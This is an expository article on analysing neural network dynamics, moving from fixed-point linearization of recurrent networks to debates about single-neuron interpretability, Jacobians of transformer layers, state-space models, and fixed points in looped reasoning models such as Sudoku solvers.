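For the three-bit memory network, fixed-point analysis has the advantage, because the network's attractors and saddles explain how it stores and switches bits, which its mostly random weights do little to explain. The slot networks of Karuvally and colleagues are an intermediate case. Suppose such a network has to repeat a sequence of s vectors forever. Its recurrent matrix passes the contents of the slots around in a circle, and all the eigenvalues that matter have a magnitude of exactly one. These eigenvalues show that the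 state repeats every s steps. But the eigenvectors can be spread evenly over all the slots, so you can't tell from them which slot holds which vector. Karuvally and colleagues argue that linearization becomes intractable when many dimensions fail to settle like this, and they recover the slots by writing the state in a different basis.

### Are single units unreadable?

The sentiment study analysed whole states because plots of single LSTM units made little sense. Circuit researchers came to distrust single neurons for a similar reason, superposition, and many of them began training a second model to decompose a network's activity into features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers in the field had misread their evidence.

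Part of the dispute concerns the neuron that responds to cats and cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that it was not responding to something they share. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, which Cammarata blames on the model's architecture in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. With ordinary improvements that later became standard, and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

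The argument extends to language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2026 that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Cammarata and others at Goodfire tested how many neurons a model needs at a time. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the rest to zero, the prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

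That figure came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Even if each neuron is readable, researchers would therefore have more neurons to interpret in a larger model. Other critics go further, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

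These findings concern image classifiers and the neurons inside transformer language models, which compute their values anew for each token. The units of an RNN also have to store information from one step to the next, and the evidence for RNNs is mixed. In the 15-task networks of Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, dynamical motifs corresponded roughly to groups of units, but only when units could not take negative values. Re-examining the sentiment networks unit by unit would be worthwhile, because the original reason for not doing so now looks weaker.

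Even if each unit were readable, the network's dynamics would still need analysis. Take two units, each of which keeps half of its own activity at every step and receives half of the other's. Both rows of the recurrent matrix are (0.5, 0.5), and its eigenvalues are 1 and 0. Alone, either unit would lose half its activity at each step, and the trace of its input would soon fade. Together they turn the state (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5) and hold it there indefinitely. One could know exactly what each unit responds to and still miss this memory, because it comes from the connections between them. Sussillo made a similar point to Huggett, saying that a single artificial unit cannot do very much and that sophisticated computation comes from connecting many of them into a dynamical system.

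### Citations and Sussillo's own view

Two of the papers above apply mechanistic interpretability to recurrent networks, and they treat Sussillo's work very differently. Karuvally and colleagues cite Sussillo and Barak as the source of the current way to interpret RNNs, and they build on the method. Their theory starts from a linear network, which they say can be obtained from a nonlinear network by finding fixed points and linearizing. Yet they discuss this work under dynamical systems and review mechanistic interpretability separately, as a field confined to networks without a recurrent state. They cite *Zoom In* and a 2015 paper for the idea of universality, but not the 2019 population study, which had tested it in RNNs.

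Like Sussillo and Barak in 2013, Rangamani asks how a trained RNN performs its task. The paper traces mechanistic interpretability to the series of articles that *Zoom In* introduced. It doesn't use fixed points, and none of its 15 references is to work by Sussillo. The population study, by contrast, used the method throughout. Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran their searches with FixedPointFinder, a software toolbox that Matthew Golub and Sussillo released in 2018.

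Most circuit researchers would recognize the aim Sussillo describes. He told Huggett that a hand-built network can show how a computation might work, but that its designer puts the explanation in from the start. He and Barak had to find the explanation in a trained network, which he believed nobody had done before with a network of any sophistication. He said textbook mathematics was enough to do this in simple cases.

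Sussillo is more cautious about brains. In an excerpt from his 2026 memoir, included in The Transmitter's *David Sussillo on persistence, luck and the bonds between life and work*, he writes that an analysis of a trained network can be translated into hypotheses about how a brain performs the same task. He had done this for the prefrontal cortex with Valerio Mante, Krishna Shenoy and William Newsome, using a network that added up one kind of evidence while ignoring another. He told Huggett that this gave them a real hypothesis in an area where the activity of single neurons had been baffling, but "whether or not it's true is anyone's guess."

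## Applying the method to transformers and newer recurrent models

Sussillo and Barak wrote that the method's success on harder problems would almost certainly depend on the task, because the task and its inputs influence how many dimensions the network's activity takes up. The later studies took on harder tasks but still used recurrent networks. Most of today's language models are transformers, which lack the single, repeatedly applied update that the method relies on.

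### Two kinds of time in a transformer

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes this as

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

where xₗ holds the vectors of all the tokens at layer l. This looks like the update of an RNN, with depth in the role of time. But f carries the subscript l because each layer has its own weights, so each layer applies a different update. A state with fₗ(x) = 0 is a fixed point of layer l and usually of no other layer. Suppose one layer moves a number halfway toward 0 and the next moves it halfway toward 1. The number 0 passes through the first layer unchanged, but the next layer turns it into 0.5. A state that stayed put through the rest of the network would be one to which the remaining layers did nothing.

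The number of steps is also small and fixed, from 6 to about 100 layers. Attractors are defined by where states end up in the long run, but a pass through a transformer stops at the last layer. Some simplified mathematical models of attention do have fixed points across layers, where all the tokens gather in one cluster. Farid compared this prediction with GPT-2 by measuring how closely the token vectors align in direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random weights, the value rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the 12 layers, much as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87, so there was little of the predicted gathering.

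The other candidate for time is text generation. The model produces a token, appends it to the text and runs again with the same weights, so here the same rule does apply at every step. But the state is the whole text so far, which grows with every token and can never return to an earlier value. This rules out a fixed point in the strict sense. The nearest equivalent is a loop in the most recent tokens, the simplest being one token repeated forever.

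The chance of leaving such a loop at any step is roughly e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the gap between the repeated token's score and the next-highest score, and T is the sampling temperature, which controls randomness. With Δ = 5, that is about 0.7% at a temperature of 1 and 0.005% at 0.5. Farid checked the relation on 12 loops in GPT-2 and found slopes 1.05 to 1.12 times the predicted ones. This is a good account of how a model gets stuck, but it explains little about how the model does a task when it isn't stuck.

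### The size of the Jacobian

The 1,000-unit network of 2013 had a Jacobian with 10⁶ entries. A transformer processing 10,000 tokens, with 10,000 numbers for each, has a state of 10⁸ numbers, so the full Jacobian of a single layer has 10¹⁶ entries. Storing it at two bytes per entry would take 20 petabytes. In models where a token can't affect earlier ones, about half the entries are zero, but the rest would still take about 10 petabytes.

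The method can be applied without building the full Jacobian matrix. A Jacobian-vector product gives the effect of one small displacement on the next state and takes about as much compute as a few runs of the layer. Repeated products can find the eigenvalues of largest magnitude, and products with the transpose give left eigenvectors and the gradient of q. A search for fixed points and a partial linearization around them are therefore feasible in principle.

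That still leaves the question of where to linearize, since a stack of different updates has no obvious point. Each eigenvector would have 10⁸ entries, spread over every token of one particular text, that someone would have to interpret. The eigenvalues of separate layers also don't combine as they do in an RNN, where k steps near a fixed point turn λ into λᵏ. For example, one layer might map (x, y) to (2y, 0) and the next might map (x, y) to (0, 2x). Both have only zero eigenvalues, which in an RNN would mean that a small disturbance soon dies out. Together they map (x, y) to (0, 4y), so a disturbance in y grows fourfold.

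### Attention with and without recurrence

*Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend* (Aitken, Cao and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to extend this line of work to attention, but it did not use fixed points. It built on the text-classification studies that Sussillo had co-authored, although he was not an author of this paper. The networks had an encoder that reads one sequence and a decoder that writes another. With attention, the decoder scores each encoder state by its dot product with the decoder's current state, then takes a weighted average of the encoder states. The paper compared recurrent networks with and without attention, and attention networks without recurrence. The networks without recurrence got word order information from position vectors added to the input, as transformers commonly do.

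They split each state into three parts:

hₜ = μₜ + χₓ + Δhₜ

Here μₜ is the average state at position t over many sequences, χₓ is the average of what remains for the word x, and Δhₜ is whatever is left. The dot product of an encoder state and a decoder state then has nine terms. On a toy task that translated letters into numbers one by one, just one of these terms, the product of the two position parts, was enough to explain attention. The word part of each letter lined up with the output weights for its translation. Both kinds of attention network worked this way and differed only in the source of the position part, which was the recurrent dynamics in one and the added position vectors in the other. The decomposition explained little in the networks without attention, because each state had to carry information about many words at once.

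On a harder task, turning commands such as "run twice" into "RUN RUN", the two networks' mechanisms differed. The recurrent network carried the verb forward, so its state after "twice" resembled its state after a second "run". In the network without recurrence, the state at "twice" couldn't depend on the earlier verb. Instead, "twice" lowered the attention score of its own position, so the preceding position, which held the verb, had the highest score. Both networks got at least 98% of the words right.

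The position term still made up more than 77% of the attention scores on this task, but in English-to-French translation none of the nine terms dominated. On the command task, subtracting the position part removed 90% of the variation among states for the same word in the recurrent network and 95% in the other network. In translation, it removed only 8% and 25%, respectively. The decomposition is therefore most useful when attention mainly follows word order. The networks also lacked self-attention, which transformers use to pass information between tokens in a sequence, so they differ greatly from modern language models.

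### Depth as time in large language models

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, treated depth as time in Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the residual stream of the last token before each attention step and each feed-forward step, which gave 64 states of 4,096 numbers for each text. When they plotted each number against its rate of change over depth, the curve circled 10.74 times on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. The circling is weaker evidence than it may seem, because almost any value that repeatedly rises and falls will circle in such a plot. The point moves right whenever the value's rate of change is positive and left whenever it is negative.

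Their perturbation test bears more directly on attractors. Using one short prompt, they replaced the state at a chosen layer with points from a grid, typically 10 by 10, in the plane of the top two principal components, and followed the displaced states through the next 12 sublayers. States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 returned toward the normal path most reliably. Paths varied widely after a displacement at layer 0, and a displacement at layer 31 had an even more drastic effect. These results fit poorly with the paper's abstract, which places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers. Each replacement also reset the other 4,094 directions to their averages, and a two-dimensional plot can't show whether the information in those directions returned. Schuessler and colleagues had found that such a plot can leave out nearly everything that produces an RNN's output.

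In a later paper, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 text samples. They worked with one token's vector at a time, which limits each matrix to about 17 million entries for a vector of 4,096 numbers but leaves out the influence of the other tokens. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which they interpreted as rotation at every depth. However, about 99% of the eigenvalues of a random real matrix with 4,096 rows are also complex, since only about 51 are real on average.

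Their result on whole stacks of layers is more informative. They multiplied the Jacobians from a given layer through the last and calculated the product's effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which a small change still makes a difference. In Llama it was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the full stack. For OLMo's full stack it was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so much of the narrowing comes from training. The leading output directions of one layer overlapped with the leading input directions of the next about as little as random directions would.

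To find the cause, they made the Jacobians' eigenvectors perpendicular while keeping the eigenvalues the same. Llama's effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4. The narrowing therefore depends heavily on the angles between the eigenvectors, which the eigenvalues don't capture. They changed the matrices, not the running model, so the result explains the linear description but doesn't test whether the model needs that structure to predict text.

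*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) fits a linear operator to the changes between layers for texts on a given topic, then uses the operator's strongest modes to identify the directions of change. This method doesn't require finding a special state, such as a fixed point. But because the operator is fitted to many texts, it may not match the Jacobian for any one of them.

### Models that repeat an update

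Newer state-space models such as Mamba use a repeated update again. They read text token by token, and each layer keeps a fixed-size state s, which it updates by s′ = As + Bu, where u is the layer's input and A and B may depend on u. If the input is constant and every eigenvalue of A has a magnitude below one, the layer has exactly one fixed point, s* = (I − A)⁻¹Bu, which can be computed without a search. This limits what fixed points can explain, because a layer with only one can't store a bit in two separate attractors, as the 2013 memory network did, and has to rely on slowly decaying modes instead.

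Looped transformers are a closer fit. They pass the residual stream through the same block of layers many times before producing a token, so the text stays constant while the state changes. This is the situation fixed-point analysis was designed for. A block usually contains several layers, and each can have its own fixed point within the loop. Suppose the two layers described earlier, one pulling halfway toward 0 and the other halfway toward 1, take turns forever. Eventually the number is ⅓ after each pass through the first layer and ⅔ after each pass through the second.

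In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues found this pattern in three of the four language models they studied. They ran each model for 128 loops on 256 grade-school maths problems and measured how far the state at each layer was from its value in the last loop. Huginn-0125, Parcae 770M and a Llama model converted to loop settled quickly, while Ouro 1.4B kept drifting. Earlier work on Huginn had found that the states of some tokens circle or slide instead of settling, but Blayney and colleagues found this rare.

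A major difference between the models is whether the block receives the original input again on every loop. Suppose the state is one number x and the input is e. With the update x′ = 0.5x, every run ends at 0, whatever the prompt was. With x′ = 0.5x + e, it ends at 2e, which depends on the prompt. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) makes the general point that loops without repeated input can easily reach stable fixed points, but those points don't depend on the input. In tests on untrained 12-layer models, Blayney and colleagues found that every design was unstable without repeated input and that repeating it made most of them stable. Ouro doesn't repeat the input, and its arrangement of normalization steps stayed unstable even when they added it.

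They then trained small versions of Parcae in which one number, ρ, set how much of the old state carried over to the next loop. Training used 8 loops on average and never more than 16. With ρ = 0.25, the model's predictions stayed about as good when it ran for more loops than in training. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse. This is good evidence that stability matters for running extra loops, because little else differed between the models. The experiment falls short of a full fixed-point analysis because ρ describes only the part of the update that copies the old state, whereas a Jacobian would also include the attention and feed-forward layers.

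Stable loops can also save computation. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) trains a non-looped network to predict where the looped model's state will end up, so that the looped model needs only one more pass from there.

Training can produce different dynamics in networks with the same design. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026) follows fixed points as a control parameter rises. In some networks, fixed points merge and vanish, as in the "ghost" example of 2013. In others, a fixed point becomes unstable through a growing rotation. A measure of rotation in the Jacobian at the resting state ranged from 0.067 to 0.140 in one group and from 0.098 to 0.190 in the other. Because these ranges overlap, the study had to tell the groups apart by tracking the eigenvalues as the parameter changed. A researcher who linearized around a single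 resting state could easily have missed the difference.

### Linearizing around a solved puzzle

Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, came closest to repeating what Sussillo and Barak did. They studied two small looped models that solve Sudoku. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters and couples a fast module to a slow one. The Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) has 7 million parameters and halts when its state has nearly stopped changing.

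Park and Rusch located fixed points with a numerical solver instead of running the models until they settled. In HRM, the solver found a fixed point that gave the correct answer for 55.2% of puzzles, close to the model's accuracy of 55.4%. For FPRM, the figures were 90.4% and 91.5%. The models' answers therefore usually seem to correspond to fixed points.

The state often took a long time to get there. Around many of the fixed points, the slowest mode of the Jacobian oscillated. In FPRM it flipped from side to side at each step, and in HRM it spiralled inward, turning by about 4 degrees at a time. To see how one slow mode can hold up everything else, write u for the displacement along it and e for the rest of the displacement:

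uₜ₊₁ = Suₜ

eₜ₊₁ = Aeₜ + Buₜ

S and A determine how fast each part would decay alone, and B passes the oscillation on to the rest of the state. If A shrinks e by 10% per step, e alone would fall to a thousandth of its size in about 66 steps. If S shrinks u by only 1% per step, u takes about 690 steps to fall that far. Because B keeps feeding u into e, e ends up decaying at the slower rate too.

Park and Rusch tested this on the original networks. Once a run had come close to a fixed point, they halved or removed the displacement along the oscillating mode, left the rest of the state unchanged and let the network continue. They used the Jacobian to predict how the rest of the state would respond and how much sooner the network would settle, without fitting any numbers to the later run. The measurements closely matched both predictions in both models. For the fixed points they analysed, factoring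 out the mode cut the median settling time from 218 to 162 layer passes in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM.

They had selected fixed points with a correct answer and an oscillating slowest mode, so the result may not apply to failed runs, and it covers only the end of the process. In a separate test on FPRM, they halved the alternating part of every update, starting before the answer had settled. Final accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 13.1). Removing a similar amount of movement in a direction that did not oscillate had no clear effect, and neither did suppressing the oscillation after the answer had settled. The kind of motion that delays settling at the end apparently helps the model find the answer earlier in the process. The linearization could not have revealed this, because it describes the area around a finished solution, and much of the model's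 computation happens before it reaches that area.
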